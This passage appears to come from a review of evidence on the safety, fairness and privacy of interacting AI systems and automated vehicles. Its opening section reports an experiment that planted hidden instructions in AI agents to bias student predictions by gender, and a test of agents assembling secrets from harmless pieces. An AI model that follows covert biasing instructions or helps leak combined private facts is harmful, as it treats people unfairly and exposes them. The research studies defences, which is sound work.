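Some of the agents had a hidden instruction to favour either female or male students in borderline cases. Wu and colleagues measured the resulting shift by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. The table gives this shift in percentage points for mathematics, with the third arrangement and an instruction to favour female students.

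| Model | Biasing one agent at a time, three effects added | Biasing all three agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu and colleagues report that the joint effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect exceeded the sum for two of the five models here, but only Gemini 3's excess is clearly larger than the margin of error. For the other three models, it was smaller.

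The conventional predictor reduced bias more reliably. When only the predicting agent had the hidden instruction, adding the predictor and the judge cut the average shift from 20.5 points to 5.4. The predictor helped because it could not receive hidden instructions, so it worked much like the verified fallback in runtime assurance. The protection was weaker when the judge was biased too.

The main weakness is that a short hidden instruction is a crude substitute for the bias a model picks up in training. The test was also small, with about 79 students in mathematics.

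In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) measured how bias changed along a chain of four AI agents, without planting any. They gave eight models 70 scenarios, such as choosing a patient for an organ transplant, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent divided 100% of its preference among the candidates, and later agents first read the earlier agents' reasons. A more uneven split counted as more biased, so a change from 60, 20 and 20 to 70, 20 and 10 raised the measure by half. Bias increased along the chain, and giving the agents roles such as doctor and lawyer did not stop the overall rise. Adding an agent told to reflect on the earlier answers reduced bias for some models, but only temporarily.

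This measure counts any strong preference as bias, whichever group it favours. A chain that grew more confident but favoured a different kind of person in each scenario would score badly, even if it treated every group equally on average. Li and colleagues did find overall preferences for younger, female and Black candidates, but the rise in measured bias along the chain is stronger evidence of growing confidence than of growing unfairness.

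### Private facts that agents combine or pass on

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) used 119 scenarios to test whether agents can stop someone from assembling a secret out of individually harmless pieces of information. In one example, one agent has the customer numbers of people who bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, another has the customers' names, and a third has information about insurance claims. A questioning agent asks each of them for its piece. Other questions need the same kind of assembly but have a harmless answer, so a good defence has to allow these while blocking the questions that would reveal a secret.

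The questioner was always the model Qwen3-32B. Three models were each tested as the guards, with several defences. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive questions on which the questioner failed completely, and the second is the share of harmless questions it answered correctly.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
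| Each guard works out what the questioner may be trying to learn | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| One guard votes several times | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| All guards share their records and any one can refuse | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

With ordinary reasoning, Qwen3-32B let the questioner succeed on 69% of sensitive questions and 69% of harmless ones. Gemini's two rates were also equal. These guards apparently did not distinguish between the two kinds of question, and when they appeared to block a secret, the questioner had probably just made a mistake.

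Working out the questioner's aim protected secrets well but reduced usefulness by 12 or 13 points for Qwen3-32B and Gemini. Sharing records did not reduce usefulness, as the questioner answered slightly more harmless questions than with no special defence. On a stricter test, which requires a guard to block a secret and allow the matching harmless question, sharing records succeeded in 53% to 62% of pairs.

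Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan, so a real attacker of similar ability might do worse. But they also gave the guards in the stronger defences a list of the combinations to protect. The city's four organisations have no such list, and they would have to share every query they received with one another to use the best defence.

A simpler leak happens when an agent passes a fact to another agent that should not have it. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied this in 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. They compared the original pairs of agents with five larger layouts of four to ten agents, in which the new agents had no permission to see the protected fact. With Qwen3-32B, the fact reached a new agent in 35% of scenarios when the agents worked under one coordinator, in about 45% when they all talked to one another,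 and in 50% when they formed a hierarchy. This rate was zero for the original pairs only because they had no new agents. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 61% and 63%, so the layout mostly affected who received the fact.

The software that connects the agents also made a large difference. In the AutoGen framework, agents in a hierarchy had to repeat a fact in each message, and it often got lost. The fact reached new agents in 34% of runs when one of them was a single step away, but in only 3% when all of them were further away. In another framework, LangGraph, the agents shared a memory, and distance gave no protection.

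Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for secrets that someone could reconstruct from several harmless messages, and confirmed none in 179,098 checks. This suggests that messages that could be combined in this way were rare in one collection of office tasks. Patil and colleagues built their scenarios to include such combinations, and their results suggest that guards with no special defence often fail when these exist. The city's trip records and incident times can also be combined to reveal a secret.

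Ogundoyin and Ikram propose a defence, RECONS, that checks each message for protected facts and disguises only those the recipient has no permission to see. This applies one element of contextual integrity, the recipient. RECONS reduced the share of protected facts that unauthorised recipients could read from 97% to 29%, about the same as deleting every detected fact. It kept 94% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 21% for deletion. However, the permitted disclosures came from only 10 of the 405 test scenarios.

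Nearly all of the remaining leaks were facts that the software failed to recognise, and 56% of facts whose sensitivity depends on context, such as a diagnosis described in ordinary prose, still leaked. Ogundoyin and Ikram did not measure how their own method affects task completion. For deletion, they quote two reductions in task completion from earlier work, 4.7 points and 30 to 65 points, which are hard to reconcile.

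### Whether layout matters more than the model

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety of a group of agents depends on how they are connected, rather than on the size of the models or how well their developers have aligned them with human values. They wrote 5,760 loan applications covering every combination of a few features, such as name, age, income and credit score. Four agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. The agents either gave their views one after another, with the last one deciding, or worked separately and left the decision to a judge agent.

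Bajaj and colleagues describe three effects. First, the order of the agents changes the result, and approvals were usually lower when the risk manager went first. Second, in a cascade, later agents follow the first one even when it is wrong. Third, in a collapse, the group approves almost everyone, so it looks fair but no longer separates good risks from bad ones. The table gives their results for Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

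| Result | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals across all 24 orders | 36% to 95% | 72% to 93% |
| Agreement between agents in a sequence | About 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Errors that later agents corrected | About 20% | Under 0.1% |
| Approvals with a judge | 98% | 82% |
| Approvals with a judge, low and high credit scores | 95% and 100% | 75% and 90% |

These figures support only part of the claim. Changing the order moved the small model's approvals by 59 points and the large model's by 22, so the effect was almost two-thirds smaller in the better model. Bajaj and colleagues' detailed results are at odds with their statement that the effect strengthens with model size. The collapse happened only with the small model, and they accept that the model's insufficient ability caused it.

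The cascade is the best evidence for their view. The large model's agents almost always agreed with one another within each order, yet at least 22% of applications must have received different decisions in the two most extreme orders. The later agents must therefore have been following the earlier ones. If the four copies of the model had agreed only because they read each application in the same way, the order would not have mattered.

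The experiment cannot test the claim about alignment because the team never varied alignment. The team also measured approvals rather than harm, and a lender that approves 93% of applicants is not necessarily less safe than one that approves 72%.

The leakage experiments provide a second test, in which the model and the connecting software both mattered more than the layout. When Ogundoyin and Ikram kept one model and changed between the five larger layouts, a fact reached a new agent in 35% to 50% of scenarios. When they changed the model, the range was from about 10% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to about 60% for GPT-5 mini. With the same model in eight different frameworks, a separate measure of leakage ranged from 0.3% to 43%. Leaving extra agents out of the layout is still the surest way to keep a fact from them.

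The effect of a layout appears to depend on the model, so testing either one alone can mislead. This makes assurance harder for the city, where one organisation could make a previously harmless arrangement unsafe by changing its model.

### Automated vehicles among human drivers

Traffic researchers can study similar questions with better data because they have recordings of real automated vehicles. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a standard model of how one vehicle follows another to such recordings, then simulated traffic with different shares of automated vehicles, sometimes spread out and sometimes clustered. The automated vehicles reduced traffic flow at low speeds and increased it at medium and high speeds.

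In most conditions, the automated vehicles were also more likely than human drivers to amplify disturbances, slowing more than the vehicle ahead had. This effect compounds when several follow one another. If each vehicle made a dip in speed 5% deeper, the dip would be 63% deeper after ten vehicles. Clustering the automated vehicles made the simulated traffic less stable even when their number stayed the same, and persistent waves of slow traffic moved backwards along the road.

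In the invented city, taxis that leave a depot together when the cheap charging hours end would form such a cluster. A test of one taxi could measure how it responds to the car in front, but the size of the wave would also depend on the electricity company's prices. The simulation left out lane changes and measured flow and stability but not crashes.

In the simulations in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), automated vehicles learn to drive by trial and error. The road carries more traffic when all vehicles are automated than when none are, but the gains are limited when only some are. *DRIFT* (2026) simulates traffic with six different shares of automated vehicles, but it bases their behaviour on an adjusted model of human driving. This kind of simulation cannot reveal peculiarities of real automated vehicles that its designers don't already know about.

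*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 63 human drivers in a driving simulator, where the share of automated trucks varied from 20% to 80%. The drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and the time they spent following a truck rose from 8% of their following time at the lowest share to 48% at the highest. The gaps they kept behind each type of vehicle did not change with the share of trucks. In this case, someone who knew how people follow each type of vehicle could have predicted the effect of the mix without testing the mix itself.

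Drivers might still change their habits after months of sharing the road with automated vehicles. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) found few methods that model how drivers and automated vehicles adapt to each other. Such models need data that tracks drivers as the share of automated vehicles grows, which does not exist at scale.

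### From laboratories to systems with owners

Small datasets can prove that an effect is possible, but they are a poor guide to its size. In the student experiment, a single biased agent produced an average shift of 25 points in mathematics when told to favour female students and 10 points when told to favour male students. In Portuguese, the figures were 6 and 16. Since the pattern reversed between two school subjects, an ambulance service can't expect any of these numbers to hold for emergency calls. The results also depend on the models used. The three that Bajaj and colleagues report in detail date from 2024, and the difference between their small and large models suggests that newer ones could behave differently.

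Prompted roles are a bigger limitation. Telling a model to act as a risk manager gives it some priorities, but a real risk department has its own data and loses money when it is wrong. Bajaj and colleagues also used the same model for all four roles and showed every agent the same application, which makes agreement more likely. Organisations with different data and models might be less prone to cascades, but if they all rented the same model from one supplier, they would unintentionally recreate the experimental conditions.

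The agents' decisions also had no consequences for anyone. Real loan applicants appeal or try another lender, and people waiting for an ambulance call again. These reactions could correct an error or make it worse. A second call about the same patient might alert the dispatcher to a mistake or make the queue longer.

Exhaustive testing takes a lot of computation, even for researchers who control the whole system. Running 5,760 loan applications through four agents in 24 orders requires about 553,000 answers from each model, and Bajaj and colleagues tested only 8 of the 24 orders with their third model, Qwen 2.5. The city's systems have many more possible states than a loan application.

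The method of comparison carries over better than the results. The four organisations could replay a month of emergency calls in a shared simulator, each running its current software on its own computers. In one set of runs, a single system would respond while the other three repeated what they did at the time. In another set, all four would respond to one another. The difference between the two sets would estimate the effect of interaction for that city's streets and software. The estimate would hold only until one of the systems changed.

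Such a replay could show that taxis leaving their depots together delay ambulances in the south, but not whether the taxi company would agree to change its charging hours.

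## Statistics from deployed systems

Operating records show what happened to real people on real streets, so unlike simulator replays, they do not depend on the quality of a model of the city. But they contain only the events that somebody chose to record, and each organisation usually keeps them only for its own system. Safety records now cover hundreds of millions of miles. There are a few good audits of equity and privacy, and very little evidence on ethical conduct.

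### What a clean record can show

The 0.5% limit from the taxi company's 600 clean siren trials is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three. If an event has a true rate of *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*np*), which drops below 5% once *np* passes 3. After *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

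Evidence about road deaths builds up very slowly by this rule. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, put the death rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the research organisation RAND did the same calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. At the 2026 rate, a fleet that had one death would need about 465 million miles, and one that had two would need about 617 million. If the invented city's 400 taxis each drove 150 miles a day, they would need more than 13 years to drive 294 million miles.

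The rule assumes that the rate stays the same for all *n* miles, even though software, streets and weather keep changing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system-safety mailing list, defends such calculations as a best case, because a claim that the evidence could not support even with everything held constant is certainly too optimistic. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for a harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

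Claims about several systems at once may concern conditions that are too rare to provide enough data. The city claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulance journeys during a power cut are delayed by more than three minutes. By the rule of three, the organisations would need 3,000 journeys during power cuts without such a delay to support this claim. With two power cuts a year and 20 journeys in each, this would take 75 years. Even that estimate is optimistic, because journeys in the same power cut are not independent.

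### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in five American urban areas. By the end of June 2026 the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

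The taxis had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The taxis also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, it divides the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It also weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

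Without the first adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the taxis would still have 74% fewer. The choice of human benchmark has a larger effect on the results for individual cities. The taxis' injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

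The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that all driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes. Of the remaining 736, they kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

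The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, but errors in that judgement are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude more than 130 of Waymo's. The results varied by city. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the taxis did 4% worse, though over few miles. IIHS used independent methods, but its mileage data came from Waymo, which provides it voluntarily. Waymo also lists the institute among its research partners.

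Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human figures come from the same areas, so this limits where the result applies but doesn't undermine the comparison there. A better objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. The study compared Waymo's taxis with recent car models and still found 90% fewer injury claims. The taxis have not driven in much snow, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day.

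The evidence that these taxis injure fewer people per mile on city streets is therefore strong, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even with no deaths, the taxis would need to drive 294 million miles to show that they matched the national death rate, and they have driven 271.3 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough for a significant result. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it includes freeways and country roads.

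### Harms that a crash count leaves out

A taxi that stops in the road appears in Waymo's comparison only if another vehicle hits it. If it stops suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other without touching it, the comparison leaves out the crash, even if the company reported it to the regulator. This is reasonable because police records do not list vehicles that made no contact, so including them only for the taxis would be unfair. But it also excludes some of the harm that the taxis could cause through other people's driving.

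Crash statistics omit harm that occurs without a crash. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo's taxis became stranded in San Francisco after a fireworks display. No injuries were reported, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), so the incident would have added almost nothing to an injury count. Emergency crews in the city also say that driverless cars block their routes and slow their responses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). These reports establish that the problem exists but do not give a rate, which would require counts of delays and ambulance journeys, and a comparison with the delays that human drivers cause.

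In the invented city, this would mean matching the ambulance service's journey times with the taxi company's position records, then comparing delays on streets with many taxis to delays on similar streets with few.

Even a complete count could mislead if the organisations reported only the average. Suppose the taxis block a lane once every 10,000 miles. At 60,000 miles a day, they would cause six blockages a day across the city, which ambulances could usually avoid. If the taxis instead caused no blockages for almost two weeks and then 80 in one evening, the average would be about the same, but a whole district would be cut off. To detect this, the organisations would need to record how many taxis stopped in the same area at the same time.

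### People whom every system fails

An average error rate is a similarly flawed measure of equity, because it does not show whether the errors keep falling on the same people. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for "systemic failures", cases that every available system gets wrong. They used an earlier audit of nine commercial systems, three for each of three tasks, on eleven test datasets. For three of these datasets, the table compares how often systemic failures occurred with how often they would occur if the systems' errors were independent.

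| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising facial expressions | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Judging whether a review is favourable | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The middle column is the product of the three error rates. In the last row, all three systems would fail the same person about twenty times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

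Improving one system did little to reduce systemic failures, the cases that all three systems get wrong. Toups and colleagues compared yearly versions of the systems from 2020 to 2022. When a system improved, on average only 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones that both other systems had failed, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. One of Amazon's updates corrected 78 systemic failures in the set of reviews and created 78 new ones.

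Systems may make the same errors because some recordings are unclear to everyone, rather than because the systems share a flaw. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty would account for the pattern only if about a quarter of the cases were around three and a half times harder than average. They consider difficulty part of the cause, but they could not test whether shared training data also contributed, because the companies disclose so little. Their audit also tracked test items rather than people, and nobody knows whether a real person would have tried all three systems.

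A smaller test, with 656 photographs of skin lesions and two diagnostic programs, showed a difference by skin colour. For the darkest skin, both programs were wrong on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. For the lightest skin, this happened slightly less often than expected. Two dermatologists made the same mistakes even more often than the programs did, but to a similar extent for every skin colour.

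### Audits of decisions about real people

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known audit of a deployed system, examined software that an American hospital system used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs well, and the bias came from the rest of the health system, which had produced the data.

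A newer audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examines both bias in single decisions and rejection across many employers. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022. For each position, a program recommended some applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the others.

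Under American guidelines, a selection method deserves scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the programs recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. The earlier analysis by pymetrics missed this because it combined all the employers, so adding more systems to an audit can hide problems as well as reveal them.

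The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Among applicants for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in these data. Among applicants for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% under the same rough assumption. One reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications.

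Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored matched the share expected if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that relying on one vendor causes the repeated rejections. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ways that several employers might reasonably care about, so some repeated rejection would happen even if every employer used its own method.

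*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a different objection. If several firms use the same ranking and each hires its top remaining candidate, someone the first firm passes over moves up the list for the next. A shared ranking might then exclude no more people than separate rankings would, although it might exclude different people. This objection is good when firms compete for a fixed list of candidates, but less convincing for pymetrics, whose programs used a fixed pass mark that did not fall when stronger candidates found jobs.

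Some of the rejected applicants might have succeeded by applying elsewhere. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its programs, at least 52 programs recommended each applicant. However, people applying for a realistic range of jobs would need to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the programs' decisions were independent. An employer would not see the extra 15 applications in its own records.

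### Re-identification in location data

Most measurements of privacy in deployed systems concern what someone could learn from a set of records. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined fifteen months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people. The records had no names and gave each person's location only to the nearest phone mast and hour. Four known points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the records coarser reduced this figure only slowly.

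A rough calculation for the city makes the result easy to believe. If the taxis make 10,000 trips a day from 100 neighbourhoods, an average neighbourhood has about four pick-ups an hour. Someone who saw Alice get into a taxi would have only about four trips to choose from. If the company published the trips with a code number for each passenger, a second sighting would usually identify her code and reveal all her other trips.

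Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset covering 60 million. They were testing the objection that people would be harder to single out in a much larger population.

To identify someone whose record is unique in a dataset, an attacker still needs the four points and a name to go with them, and another organisation's records can supply both. In *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2018), Kondor and colleagues compared a phone company's records with public transport card records, each covering millions of people. For people who made three or four journeys a day, they expected to match the correct pair of records in about 17% of cases after one week and more than 55% after four weeks. This is the most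 relevant of these results to a system of systems because the risk came from two organisations' ordinary records and grew as both kept collecting them.

These figures all measure how easily someone could identify people. Nobody knows how often this happens, because a person who traces a neighbour's movements has no reason to report it and the neighbour may never find out.

### Why safety has the most data

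Crashes are easier to count than the other harms because they are visible and somebody usually has to pay for them. Police and insurers were recording them long before driverless cars existed, which provides a benchmark from human drivers, and miles driven are an obvious basis for comparing rates. The US government also requires driverless car companies to report their crashes.

Even so, the safety data depend on voluntary disclosure. American companies have to report crashes but not how far their cars drive, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate for only one company in its study, Waymo. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

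An equity audit also needs a record of each person's group and a way to follow that person from one system to another, and organisations often lack these. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues could follow people across employers only because one vendor served all of them, and their access ended in December 2025. The four organisations in the city have no common vendor and no common identifier for residents. Creating a common identifier would make the equity audit easier, but it would also make it easier to do the kind of matching that Kondor and colleagues measured.

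Small administrative choices can also remove data. According to Waymo, the postcode field was removed from the federal crash form in June 2025 and restored that September. During those months, outside researchers had less information to check whether crashes were concentrated in poorer districts.

There is no agreed event to count when measuring ethical conduct. The city could record how many complaints received a proper review within ten working days, as its accountability claim requires. But a low number of complaints might mean either that the four organisations behave well or that residents do not know which one to complain to.

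### How updates reduce the value of past records

The long clean record that the rule of three requires usually spans many versions of the software. The city's taxis drive about 840,000 miles in the two weeks between updates. If a version caused no deaths in that time, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be about 357 per 100 million miles, or 350 times the American rate. To support a stronger claim, the company has to use records from earlier versions and justify treating them as relevant.

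Conservative Bayesian inference can quantify the evidence in old records. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) used a version of it to combine road-test records with what engineers knew about a car beforehand. An assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs, so the method uses the least favourable one and reports the lowest confidence consistent with the data.

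Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. They assumed 80% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They wanted to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provided as much evidence for this claim as about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding the 1,000 winter ones raised confidence in the claim from 84% to about 90%. Further winter driving would add little, because it cannot rule out the possibility that summer is more dangerous.

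Software updates are probably harder to allow for than a change of season, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave them to future work. For illustration, suppose each fortnightly update reduced the value of all earlier driving to 12%, as the change of season did. Miles from the previous version would count for 12%, those from the one before for 1.4%, and so on. All the taxis' past driving would be worth about two days of driving with the current version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more pessimistic about machine learning, and says that using any data from earlier versions is likely to be infeasible because engineers cannot explain how the models work.

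Waymo combines the data from all its software versions, partly because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for a significant result. It treats the combined record as a check on its process for approving releases, and uses separate tests to decide whether each new version is safe enough. This use of the data is reasonable because, if dozens of versions have all had low crash rates, the process that approved them is probably good, and the next version will probably be good too.

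However, this means counting the evidence in releases instead of miles. After a year of fortnightly updates without a seriously faulty one, the company has 26 clean releases, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 11% on the chance that the next one is faulty. A bad release would also reach all 400 taxis at once, though the company could limit the damage by installing each version on a few taxis first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method, which increases a fleet's exposure only as safe operation raises the lower limit on confidence. But a trial on ten taxis would be unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only when eighty taxis stop in the same district.

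The taxi company knows when it has changed its own software, but it could not tell from its crash record when another organisation's change, such as the new siren, made the earlier miles less relevant.

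## Accidents and harms in linked systems

After a serious accident, official investigators can collect logs, recordings and testimony from everyone involved and put them on one timeline. Their reports are the best evidence of how harm arises between systems, but poor evidence of how often, because nobody investigates the days when the same systems worked together without trouble.

### Eight infrastructure failures

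Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, reviewed failures of this kind for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission. They chose eight of sixteen candidates, selecting failures that crossed sector boundaries and involved different kinds of dependence. The eight are a tunnel fire in Baltimore (2001), a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada (2003), the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot (2005), floods in Gloucestershire (2007), Superstorm Sandy (2012), Storm Desmond (2015), and two disruptions to British railways in 2019. The organisations involved had the same problem as the four in the invented city, although these were not AI accidents.

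In the clearest example, from London in December 2019, trains stopped for an hour even though every device had followed its own rules. A power surge reached railway equipment, and four signalling control systems disconnected themselves to avoid damage, which turned all the signals red. Three backup power systems did not start because they responded only to a loss of power, not to a surge. The disruption lasted until the next morning.

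Four months earlier, two generating sites had reduced their output after a lightning strike. The grid was back to normal within 14 minutes, but protective software had stopped 60 trains. About half of them could not move until an engineer arrived, because the software did not let drivers restart them. The railway was partway through upgrading this software, so trains reacted differently to the same event.

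Backups can fail together, as they did in the 2003 blackout. The road tunnel between Detroit and Windsor lost all four of its separate power feeds, and some companies found that their supposedly independent backup sites were also inside the blackout area. These arrangements would have withstood one broken cable, but they all depended on the same regional grid.

A freight train caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore, and the heat broke a water main and melted cables that carried internet traffic for much of the country. The city did not know about a void in the tunnel wall directly below the main, because the organisations that worked in and around the tunnel had not reliably told one another about their changes.

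The review draws on published literature and interviews with systems experts, according to the National Infrastructure Commission's *Resilience*. Carhart and colleagues accept that some of the eight events involve fairly simple chains of failure, often after extreme weather or a predictable breakdown. The London disruption is therefore stronger evidence than the storms are that interaction alone can cause a failure.

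### The mid-air collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Two systems should have prevented this. An air traffic controller in Zurich was watching both aircraft on radar and giving instructions by radio. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby traffic and, when a collision is close, issues commands for one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS did not send these commands to the controller.

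BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the last two minutes from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe gets a conflict alert, but cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 103 | Last chance for a normal descent to keep the aircraft the required distance apart |
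| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone at two workstations, on two radio frequencies, while a colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know the alert was missing.

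In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. Their documents did not make clear which instruction to follow. The aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command but also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The TCAS guide used in their training included a description of the device as a "back-up" to air traffic control.

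There was no single clear rule about which instruction took priority. TCAS could guarantee a safe distance only if neither crew manoeuvred against it, and the rules did not ensure this. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said. It later recommended that aircraft automatically send TCAS commands to controllers. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide rules, gave TCAS priority in November 2003.

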